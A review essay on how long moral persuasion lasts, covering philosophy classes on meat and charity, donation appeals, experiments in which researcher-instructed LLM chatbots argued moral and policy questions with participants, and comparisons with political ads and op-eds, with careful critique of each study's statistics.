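Moral arguments may need more than a few minutes to work. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 Princeton students taking an introductory moral philosophy course and 62 who weren't. The students rated controversial practices, such as abortion, the death penalty and eating meat, at the start and end of the semester. They also said how much each answer relied on intuition and how much on deliberation.

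The philosophy students' answers moved 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did, or about 4 percentage points. The philosophy students were also more likely to change sides. The researchers saw no change on two questions, about seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, that the course ran out of time to cover. This makes it more likely that the teaching, rather than university life in general, caused the other changes.

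Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to deliberate more became more confident but didn't change their views more. Oktar and colleagues suggest that philosophy teachers change minds mainly by giving students reasons to doubt their intuitions. This could explain why students who relied most on intuition at the start sometimes changed the most, which neither a pure rationalist nor a pure intuitionist would expect.

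The students had chosen whether to take philosophy, although the two groups began with similar views. The researchers counted movement in either direction, so students who had only become less settled in their views would look like students convinced by an argument. They last measured the students' views at the end of the course.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The most informative research on moral argument also measured what people bought. Cokelet, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Peter Singer did this in their 2020 comparison of classes on meat and on charity at the University of California, Riverside. Students in the meat group were assigned an essay by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They could also watch an 11-minute film that included footage from such farms.

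All three researchers expected the students' opinions to change. Singer and Cokelet also expected the students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel, who had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable difference in what they bought.

After excluding absent students and a few others, the researchers had a sample of 1,143. Most of these students answered an anonymous questionnaire about a week after the discussions, and the researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for those who paid with their student cards. They focused particularly on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, because most snacks and drinks contain no meat.

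| | Meat ethics | Charitable giving |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, after | 45.3% | 51.9% |
| All purchases with meat, before | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| All purchases with meat, after | 24.8% | 28.7% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Meat's share of larger purchases fell by more than 6 percentage points in one group and hardly changed in the other. Most of the fall seems to have come from many students eating somewhat less meat, rather than from a few giving it up altogether. Among 133 students with at least five larger purchases after the discussion, the researchers found only two clear vegetarians, and one of them had bought no meat before the discussion either.

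Students' opinions only weakly predicted their purchases. The correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of a student's larger purchases that contained meat was −0.13, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Even a stated plan to choose other food had a correlation of −0.22. The class may have changed some students' shopping by making them act on a belief they already had, or by making meat less appetising, without changing what they thought was right.

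A second test of behaviour found no difference between the groups. The researchers sent every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that was advertising new vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used it, and 10 per cent of those in each group chose a meal without meat or fish. With so few vouchers used, the true difference could have been up to about 6 percentage points in either direction, so this doesn't contradict the result from the receipts.

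Students in the charity class, which had the same format, read an essay by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were *less* likely than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries (*d* = 0.25). They may have resented the demand, or realised how much they would have to give up. Cokelet and Schwitzgebel had chosen meat partly because students' opinions about it varied widely and were probably unstable. A well-known argument, a discussion and a sympathetic teacher aren't enough to persuade people who aren't ready to change their minds.

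### The later study, with and without a film

It was unclear which part of the meat class had worked. All the teaching assistants who led its discussions were vegetarians, and students may have copied them. The film might have mattered more than the argument. Students who watched all of it were more likely to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical, but they may have chosen to watch it because they already thought so.

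In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to separate these influences. This time every student in three philosophy classes studied the ethics of meat. Half of the discussion groups began with the film. In the other half, the assistants showed no film and tried to keep the discussion unemotional. Most of the assistants ate meat, and nearly all taught both kinds of group. Students answered a questionnaire at the start of term and again within days of the discussion, and 730 remained in the analysis.

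At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The assistant left the room while they decided. The researchers also had receipts for 113 of the students and for 226 others who weren't in the classes.

| | Film | No film | Not in the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, before | 35% | 37% | – |
| Called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, after | 51% | 56% | – |
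| Pledged to avoid it for 24 hours | 36% | 41% | – |
| All purchases with meat, before | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| All purchases with meat, after | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, after | 37% | 47% | 53% |

The film made no detectable difference to opinions or pledges, and reading and calm discussion did just as well without it. This is some of the best evidence here that arguments can change a moral belief without shocking pictures. But students outside the classes did not fill in the questionnaire, so part of the rise could come from six weeks of other teaching or from answering the same questions twice. These probably account for little of it, because the rise is close to the 14 pp difference in the 2020 study, which had a control group.

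The purchase data are harder to interpret. Meat purchases fell most among students who saw the film. Among the other students, the fall was barely significant across all purchases and not significant for larger purchases. Far fewer students had paid by card than the researchers expected, so the study had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2020. The difference between the film and non-film groups could also be due to chance.

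Students' purchases fell about as much when their assistants ate meat as when their assistants were vegetarian. But assistants may have influenced pledges by telling students what they themselves ate. When assistants revealed that they were vegetarian, 31 per cent of students pledged, compared with 20 per cent when assistants revealed that they weren't.

Students probably also influenced one another. The share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent in one discussion group to 79 per cent in another. One assistant reported that before she had left the room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. A third of the students who answered the second questionnaire said they had pledged and kept their word. Because every discussion group was offered the pledge, the study can't show how much of the fall in meat purchases came from the arguments and how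 much from making a promise and trying a day without meat.

### How long students bought less meat

In the 2020 study, the researchers expected the effect on purchases to fade but found no sign that it did. Meat made up 47 per cent of the meat group's larger purchases in the first two weeks after the discussion and 45 per cent over the whole period after it. Most students had their discussion in November and the receipts ended in late December, so Cokelet and Schwitzgebel estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks. They had too few receipts to rule out a gradual decline.

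The receipts in the 2021 study ended about ten weeks after the discussions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to look for effects lasting a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

The economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) tracked the decline more closely. They gave half of ten economics classes at Occidental College a talk of about 55 minutes on meat's effects on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The other half heard a talk about economic inequality. The researchers then followed 215 students for an academic year, recording an average of 229 meals each, compared with 28 purchases per student in the 2020 Riverside study. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of purchases straight after the talk, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year. The control group stayed between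 65 and 67 per cent.

On these figures, a change that looked stable for weeks could have disappeared within months. But the same economists later reported a much more durable effect in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), so the return to old habits in the first account is weaker evidence of fading than it seems. Neither result measures the effect of moral argument alone, since some students may have eaten less meat for their health.

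### Written arguments for giving to charity

Donations offer a simpler test, because an experimenter can show someone an argument and immediately ask for money. Balafoutas and Rezaei (2022), in *Moral suasion and charitable giving*, let 2,426 people either keep $3, or keep $2 and have $3 go to UNICEF. Before choosing, each person either received a message that another participant had picked from a list or learned that the other participant had sent none.

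| Message | Donated |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a duty to help those in need | 49.6% |
| Donating helps those in need and creates the most total benefit | 47.5% |
| No message | 41.7% |
| People should look after their own income | 41.8% |

The appeal to duty raised donations by about 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 15. The appeal to consequences had a somewhat smaller effect, which could more easily be due to chance. Telling people that a virtuous person would donate, or simply telling them to donate, had no significant effect. When the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, the effects of duty and consequences were no longer significant. The researchers also compared five messages with no message, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance.

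An extra group of 200 people had no sender, and only 34 per cent of them donated. The difference between this group and people who knew a sender had stayed silent was almost as large as the effect of the best argument. The difference may be due to chance, or the thought of another person watching or caring may matter about as much as what that person says.

A longer argument can be more effective. *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (Lindauer et al., 2020) tested a version of Singer's shallow pond argument. Most people think they would have to save a child drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruined their clothes, and Singer argues that the child's distance from them makes no moral difference. The argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a child in need. Using both together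 was not significantly better than using one.

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Christopher McVey had less success with philosophical arguments in their own donation experiments. Schwitzgebel then held a public contest for an argument that would persuade people to give, and the winning entry, by Lindauer and Singer, increased donations. Because a contest selects the best of many attempts, this result doesn't show that a typical argument works.

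All these donors decided within minutes of reading, and the effect of what they read could fade later. In an experiment by Dal Bó and Dal Bó, which Balafoutas and Rezaei describe, players repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared pot. Moral messages raised their contributions, but the effect soon wore off. It lasted longer when players could punish one another, perhaps because the possibility of punishment gave them a reason to keep following the message.

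### What nobody measured

Of these researchers, only Horne and colleagues measured a moral belief straight after the intervention and again later, and they waited six hours. The 2020 meat study found a 14 pp difference in opinion after about a week, but there was no earlier questionnaire to show whether the difference had shrunk by then.

The researchers tracked purchases for much longer than beliefs, but the two were only weakly correlated, so purchases are not a reliable record of belief. A student who goes back to buying chicken sandwiches in the spring may have decided that Rachels was wrong, or she may still agree with him and eat meat anyway. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask both her and the students who had studied charity, in the spring, whether eating meat was wrong.

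## Experiments in which AI argued about moral questions

Four teams have measured people's opinions on moral questions before they argued with an LLM, straight afterwards and at least a week later. One team concluded that the change in opinion had grown after two weeks, while another found that more than half of it had disappeared after one week. The earliest well-known experiment had no follow-up, but it suggested that a few sentences from a chatbot could change a person's moral judgment.

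### Advice about trolley cases

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) describes an online experiment that used ChatGPT's answers to a moral question. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it repeatedly, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them as a screenshot of a conversation. The participant then judged one of two cases. In the switch case, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the bridge case, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger into its path.

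In both cases, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who had read one against it. Most people normally object to pushing the stranger, but in this experiment the majority followed the advice. The researchers gave half the participants the same arguments but attributed them to "a moral advisor", with no mention of ChatGPT. This made no clear difference in the switch case. In the bridge case the advisor seemed to have more influence than ChatGPT, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

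Participants didn't realise how much the advice had influenced them. Eighty per cent said they would have given the same verdict without it. But the verdicts they said they would have given without the advice still depended on which advice they had read, in most comparisons about as strongly as their actual verdicts did.

The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Because this check came after the advice, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Every participant received advice, so the experiment could measure the difference between the two kinds of advice but not the effect of each. Participants gave their only verdict within minutes of reading the advice, so some may have changed their minds again later that day.

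Contradictory advice also tends to cancel out across many users, and later models gave more consistent advice. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each case 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024. When asked whether to pull the lever in the switch case, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, while the newer o1-mini answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the stranger, but o1-mini did in 40 per cent of its answers. The study used only one wording for each case and required a yes or no, so the models might have given more varied advice in an ordinary conversation.

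### A rule-based and an outcome-based chatbot

Lyu and colleagues let people argue with the AI, whereas Krügel and colleagues gave them one short text to read. Lyu and colleagues' rule-based and outcome-based LLMs were both GPT-4o with different instructions. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two LLMs and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone for a third time. The discussions were long for this kind of research, with about 49 exchanges per person.

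The researchers used process dissociation to calculate a rule score and an outcome score from each person's answers. Each LLM raised the score that matched its own way of reasoning and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on rule scores and 0.98 on outcome scores. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, about 59 and 74 per cent of what they had been. In raw scores, 58 and 82 per cent of the gaps remained. The outcome figure is higher in raw scores because people's outcome scores had become more spread out by the last session, which lowers *d*.

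Lyu and colleagues describe this in their abstract as "only slight decay", which is fair for the outcome scores but not for the rule scores, where about two-fifths of the gap had gone. They also suggest that a shift towards outcomes lasts better than a shift towards rules, because only the second faded significantly. But the rule-based group's rule score fell by 0.23 and the outcome-based group's outcome score by 0.16, and with about 60 people in each group, the difference between those falls could easily be due to chance. The remaining gaps are also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.17 to 0.89 for the gap in rule scores at two weeks.

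Of the 0.38 points by which the gap in rule scores shrank, 0.15 came from the *outcome-based* group, whose rule scores rose once the discussions were over. Those people may have been recovering from the LLM's influence, or rule scores may simply rise when people judge the same dilemmas a third time. Here too, without a control group that had never talked to an LLM, it is unclear which explanation is right.

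A bigger problem is that the study reused the same dilemmas. By the last session, participants had discussed all 20 with an LLM and given a verdict on each right afterwards. Someone who remembered even half of those verdicts would look more rule-based or outcome-based than before, even if her moral thinking had not changed. The researchers could have tested this by including dilemmas participants had never seen.

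Their second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include a control group that judged the dilemmas without an LLM. Compared with this group, the rule-based LLM raised rule scores (*d* = 0.77) and lowered outcome scores (*d* = 0.75). The outcome-based LLM raised outcome scores (*d* = 0.67) and had no clear effect on rule scores. Because the two LLMs moved outcome scores about equally far in opposite directions, the gap between their groups was about twice the effect of either one, and so overstates the influence of a single chatbot.

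Afterwards, participants rated the eleven proposed policies. The researchers estimated how much of the LLMs' influence on these ratings came through the change in moral scores. By raising rule scores, the rule-based LLM reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all eleven. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by an estimated 0.5 points for free choice on abortion, 0.4 for compulsory vaccination and 0.3 for using torture to interrogate terrorists. These effects don't follow party lines, since the same LLM reduced support for restricting gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are wary of taking part in anything that might be wrong, and feel safer leaving things as they are than voting for something new.

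The outcome-based LLM had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. This makes sense, because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be. The rule-based result needs more caution, because the researchers randomly assigned people to LLMs but could not randomly assign their rule scores. If people with high rule scores dislike new policies for some other reason, such as general caution, the method would wrongly count some of that dislike as an effect of the LLM. The researchers also did not ask about the policies again later.

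### Did the effect of a five-minute conversation grow?

Teng and colleagues make the boldest claim about duration, reporting that their chatbot influenced moral ratings more after two weeks than on the day itself. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom answered the follow-up. Each participant had eight spoken conversations in Chinese with chatbots built on ByteDance's LLM Doubao. In four, a chatbot tried to change the participant's rating of a minor wrong, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. In the other four, the participant rated a similar act but then chatted about something neutral. Each participant's ratings of these four undiscussed acts served as the control.

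| Average rating of wrongness (1 to 9) | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because 21 participants had rated all four of the acts they discussed at 5 or higher, so the chatbot never argued with them for a clearly stricter view.

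In the two weeks between the second and third ratings, average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction both when it had argued for a stricter view and when it had argued for a more lenient one, but neither change was close to significant (p > 0.999 for the stricter view and p = 0.69 for the lenient one). Ratings in the lenient case fell by 0.17 points, as did ratings of the undiscussed acts.

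The claim of growth comes from the paper's values for Cohen's *d*. For the stricter view, it gives 1.58 right after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later. For the lenient view, among the same 26 people, it gives 0.74 and 1.04. These figures do not fit the paper's other results. If *d* were 1.04 in a group of 26, the p-value would be far below 0.001, but the paper reports 0.048. The reported p-values fit almost exactly if the figures are instead the standard deviations of the individual changes. Cohen's *d* is the average change divided by that standard deviation, so its true values would be about 0.79 and 0.65 for the stricter view and 0.54 and 0.51 for the lenient one. The variation between participants, rather than the effect, probably grew over the two weeks.

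It is harder to tell whether the effect even held steady, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean moves them the same way. The neutral row in the table can't correct for this, since it mixes high first ratings with low ones. The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same flaw. It counts most moves towards the middle as successful persuasion for acts that participants discussed, but for undiscussed acts it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift towards the middle largely cancels out.

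In their supplement, the researchers address the problem by splitting the undiscussed acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed significantly during the few minutes between the first and second ratings, while ratings of the discussed acts did. The difference was clear for the stricter view (p = 0.008) and borderline for the lenient one (p = 0.045), so the immediate effect is probably real.

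Two weeks later, ratings of the undiscussed acts had fallen significantly where they started high (p = 0.005) and risen a little where they started low. Ratings of the discussed acts stayed level over the same period, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if ratings of the undiscussed acts were moving in the direction the chatbot had pushed, the part of the change that only the chatbot could explain was shrinking. Ratings of the discussed acts may have stayed level because two movements cancelled out. As participants forgot the conversation, they would have drifted back towards their usual opinions, but for many of them those opinions were milder than the first ratings they happened to give. To settle this, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third between discussed acts and undiscussed acts that started at the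 same level, but the supplement compares only the first rating with the second and the second with the third.

The results on punishment are weaker. Right after the conversation, ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved had moved in the chatbot's direction slightly more than in the control condition (p = 0.026), but two weeks later the difference was undetectable (p = 0.62). When the chatbot argued for leniency, the punishment people wanted barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 and then 6.2. When it argued for a stricter view, their ratings rose from 3.2 to 3.9 and then to 4.3, and only the two-week rating was significantly higher than the initial one. The paper's explanation is that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only wrongness, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate step. That may be right, but someone who sincerely comes to think less badly of a manager's favouritism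 would normally want a milder penalty too, so the result also fits the possibility that people mainly adjusted their answers to the question they had just discussed.

### Selling kidneys, followed for 18 weeks

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for much longer and had a better control group. The question was whether buying and selling kidneys should be legal. Sheen chose this question because experts and the public disagree. About 80 per cent of economists support the idea, compared with 44 per cent of the American public.

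The 632 participants were Americans recruited online. Most stated their view to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which argued for legal organ sales and answered up to three replies. Depending on the group, it appealed to overall benefit, people's rights over their own bodies, emotion, or a story about a woman who needs a transplant. The control group spent about as long, four minutes, writing a paragraph explaining their own view, so self-persuasion alone can't account for a difference between the groups.

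| | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 632 | 499 | 449 | 350 |
| Effect compared with the control group (*d*) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Share retained | – | 62% | 33% | 31% |

The effects at seven and eighteen weeks are not statistically significant. The thesis nevertheless concludes that the change lasted, because it also compares the persuaded participants with their own starting point. Among those who answered at 18 weeks, their average support had risen from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale (p = 0.012), while the control group's had gone from 3.61 to 3.57. But a significant rise in one group and no significant change in another doesn't show that the groups differ, particularly when the second group is down to 85 people. The persuaded group rose by 0.36 points more than the control group, or 4.5 pp. The 95 per cent interval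 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points, so the lasting effect could be larger than the average change on the first day, or there could be none. (The *d* of 0.13 at 18 weeks also looks slightly too low. The test result printed beside it implies about 0.18, which would put the share retained at 43 per cent.)

The thesis also reports that only the stories still had an effect at seven weeks. This again rests on one result that just reached significance (*d* = 0.22, p = 0.045) and three that just missed it (*d* between 0.14 and 0.19). A direct comparison found no sign that the conditions differed. The arguments were also not very distinct. In Sheen's sample conversations, the chatbot that was supposed to argue from rights added that legal sales would save more lives, and the one arguing from overall benefit brought up people's freedom to make decisions about their own bodies.

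In a second experiment, about two-thirds of the 867 participants discussed either kidney sales or free trade with the newer GPT-4o, while the control group again wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. This time the chatbot told people why their own party favoured the policy or why the opposing party was against it. The effect compared with the control group was *d* = 0.36 right after the conversation and 0.13 a week later, when it was no longer significant. About 36 per cent of the effect remained after a week, compared with 62 per cent in the first experiment. The effect might have faded faster because telling people what their party thinks appeals to their loyalty as much as it gives them an argument, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

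### Transgender rights

Most of Sheen's participants had probably given little thought to kidney markets, but many people already had firm opinions on transgender rights, the subject of *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026). In November 2024, when the US election had made the issue especially prominent, the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 US adults either to discuss it with GPT-4o or to go straight to the final questions.

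The researchers modelled the conversation on deep canvassing, in which trained campaigners talk with people at their doors, listen without judging and invite them to reflect on their own experiences. In an earlier study, such conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The chatbot had about six exchanges to achieve a similar effect. Before the conversation, participants answered questions about how much weight they gave to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers instructed the chatbot to appeal to whichever mattered most to each participant. For example, it might talk about suffering to someone who valued care most, and about the views of medical associations to someone who valued authority most.

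The researchers measured people's warmth towards transgender people, their agreement with statements about equal rights, and their willingness to do things like sign a petition. They also combined all three into an index. These are their estimates after adjusting for differences between the groups and for people who dropped out:

| | Right after | One week later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
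| Combined index (SD units) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 43% |
| Warmth (0 to 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 | 43% |
| Willingness to act (SD units) | 0.23 | 0.04 | 19% |
| Agreement with equal rights (SD units) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 99% |

All four effects were significant right after the conversation, but none was a week later. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded and that people may need reinforcement to keep them. That is a reasonable summary of the first three rows, but the last row is the closest to a moral belief, covering statements such as that transgender people deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans. The conversation affected these answers less than the others, and the estimate did not shrink over the week. It is no longer significant because far fewer people answered the second survey, which made the estimate less precise. The interval runs from just below zero to 0.20, so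 the effect could have faded completely or could still be twice as large as the first-day estimate.

More than half of each group did not return after a week. During the first session, 12 per cent of those assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others. People who dislike the subject are probably more likely to quit a chatbot that keeps raising it, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, only the immediate effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. Because the control group had no conversation, some of the first-day effect may reflect friendly attention or a wish to please.

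The tailoring didn't work quite as planned either, because the chatbot relied most heavily on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant's own priorities. Participants' warmth rose by about 5 points more when the chatbot appealed to both of the concerns they ranked highest than when it appealed to neither, but the researchers could not detect this advantage a week later. They did not randomise how well the chatbot matched each person, so people who were easier to match may also have been easier to persuade.

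Prejudice can also rest on factual claims that a chatbot can show to be false. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and had some of them discuss it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conversation substantially reduced their belief. Crabtree and colleagues suspect that gains against prejudice fade faster than factual corrections. This may be because learning that a story is untrue gives people a specific reason not to go back to it, while a reminder that fairness matters teaches them nothing new and is easy to stop thinking about.

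### Animals and giving

Researchers have also had chatbots discuss the two subjects that philosophers tested most thoroughly in the classroom. Karakaş and Jaeger (2024), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, gave 101 people a short, open-ended conversation about meat with ChatGPT-4o. The version published in 2025 reports that participants were less committed to eating meat afterwards, and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken. That pattern makes sense, since an argument can more easily cast doubt on whether people need meat than on whether they enjoy it. But the researchers only compared answers before and after a single conversation, so they could not tell whether participants were persuaded or just being polite, or how long any change lasted.

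In *Wild Narratives* (2024), 240 people each talked with one of eight versions of a chatbot that spoke as if it were an animal. Afterwards, those whose chatbot told its story in the first person had more positive attitudes towards animals and stronger intentions to help them. First-person stories may work as Haidt would predict, by prompting sympathy instead of supplying a premise.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals by LLMs with appeals by people and found that the LLMs' appeals were more effective. It also describes an experiment by White and colleagues in which people donated more after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after one on an unrelated topic. A donation shows that an appeal worked at that moment, but not whether the donor now thinks she has a duty to give, which is the belief that would have to last.

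### Why the results differ

| Study | People at the start and at the last follow-up | Moral question | Last follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | 767 analysed | Sacrificing one person to save five | None | Not measured |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 160, then 124 analysed | 20 dilemmas about causing harm | 2 weeks | 59% (rules) and 74% (outcomes) of the gap between two persuaded groups |
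| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | 274 analysed | The same kind of dilemmas, and 11 policies | None | Not measured |
| Teng and colleagues | 53, then 47 | Minor wrongs | 2 weeks | 100% or more against the neutral condition, but probably less after allowing for regression to the mean |
| Sheen, first experiment | 632, then 350 | Legal kidney sales | 18 weeks | 31% to 43%, not significant |
| Sheen, second experiment | 867, then 678 | Legal kidney sales or free trade | 1 week | 36%, not significant |
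| Crabtree and colleagues | 2,877, then 1,155 | Transgender rights | 1 week | 43% on the combined index, not significant |
| Karakaş and Jaeger | 101 | Eating meat | None | Not measured |

The two experiments with the highest shares of the initial change retained were also the smallest, and neither had a suitable control group. In the three larger experiments with a separate control group and a follow-up, the main effect was no longer distinguishable from zero by the last measurement. The results therefore differ partly because the methods do. Without its control group, Sheen's first experiment would have looked much more like the two smallest. The persuaded participants' support for kidney sales rose by about 0.57 points on the first day and was still 0.32 points above its starting level after 18 weeks, which would count as 56 per cent retained.

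Crabtree and colleagues found a larger loss after one week than Lyu and colleagues did after two, so the length of the wait explains less than one might expect. A likelier explanation is what happened to participants in the meantime. People rarely encounter the crying baby dilemma at work or in the news, so there was little to pull participants away from the last answer they gave. Transgender rights, by contrast, were widely debated in November 2024, and participants would have gone back to the friends, programmes and politicians that had shaped their views. If this is right, laboratory dilemmas overstate how long a change would last on questions that people argue about in everyday life.

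The amount of persuasion also varied. The participants who discussed 20 dilemmas with an LLM heard the same way of reasoning applied repeatedly, which gave them practice in using it. Sheen's participants replied to a chatbot three times about a single policy. No experiment has varied only the length of a moral conversation, so it isn't clear how much the extra practice contributed.

Chance could also explain much of the apparent disagreement. For the combined index of support for transgender rights, the interval at one week includes both no remaining effect and the full first-day estimate. The rule scores in the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues are almost as uncertain. Nearly all of these results are compatible with about half of the effect remaining after one or two weeks.

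These follow-up experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Doubao 1.5, all much weaker than the models people use now. A better model would probably produce a larger immediate effect, but that effect might not last any longer. Sheen's participants kept no more of their new opinion after talking with GPT-4o than after talking with GPT-3.5, although the chatbots' arguments and some of the topics also differed.

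## How fast persuaded opinions fade over months

Sheen asked participants about kidney sales again after 18 weeks, the longest follow-up among the experiments on moral arguments by AI. By then, too few people responded to distinguish a small effect from no effect. Researchers have followed larger groups for longer after conversations with AI about government policy. In the longest of these studies, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. Whether that is a lot depends on how long people stay persuaded by advertisements, newspapers and other people.

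### How long human persuasion lasts

The effects of most political advertising wear off within days. In January 2006, the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers randomly choose when its television advertisements would start in 18 parts of the state and how often they would run. The main advertisement contained hardly any argument; Perry said he was proud of Texas, over pictures of landscapes, schools and doctors' offices. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked voters' reactions with a telephone poll in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing improved by 4.7 percentage points in weeks when the advertisements aired. The following week the effect was −0.2 points, too small to detect.

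Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the speed of fading more finely. They matched interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements that had run in each person's area over the previous six weeks. An advertisement lost half its influence in about four days, and 5 to 10 per cent remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the half-life was only one or two days. They found no lasting effect in those races, but few of the candidates had advertised early enough for one to show. The advertisements were not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for news and other campaigning at the same time.

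The estimated half-life also depends heavily on which curve researchers fit. For the presidential advertisements, simple exponential decay gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens, gave 2 days. Curves with that shape fitted slightly better.

Hill and colleagues explain the shape of this curve by two ways of forming an opinion. Some people form an opinion when a pollster asks for it, from whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement influences them only while they remember it. Others adjust an overall judgement as each message arrives, and can keep that judgement long after forgetting the message. The second way takes more effort and is probably less common, at least for advertising. With a mixture of the two, most of the effect would fade quickly and a small part would last. The researchers inferred this from the shape of the curve and earlier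 laboratory work, and had no direct evidence of how voters were thinking.

The effects of newspaper opinion pieces last much better. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 people online and showed most of them one of five published articles, all arguing for libertarian positions such as a flat income tax. People spent two to four minutes reading. On average, the articles moved opinion on their own subject by 0.52 standard deviations (the figure in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*) and left opinions on the other subjects almost unchanged. About half of the effect remained after ten days. It was about the same size after 30 days, though the researchers had expected it to keep shrinking.

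One of the five articles, a defense of Wall Street, came close to a moral question. After reading it, people rated their confidence in bankers and brokers "to do the right thing". Their confidence rose by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, the largest shift of the five on the main questions. Most people probably had no settled view of what bankers contribute to the economy, which would have made them easier to persuade.

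The human result closest to a lasting moral change comes from doorstep canvassing about transgender people, which the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016. Crabtree and colleagues modelled their chatbot on this canvassing. The canvassing's effect lasted at least three months, while the chatbot's had shrunk by more than half within a week. The canvassers spoke to voters in person and Crabtree's participants typed their replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between people and AI.

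Attention probably explains much of why articles have longer-lasting effects on opinion than advertisements do. Viewers can ignore an advertisement, and a rival's may follow it in the same break. An article takes several minutes to read and gives readers reasons they can remember. A conversation with an AI requires at least as much attention, so opinion pieces are a better comparison for it than television advertisements.

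### Conversations about conspiracy theories

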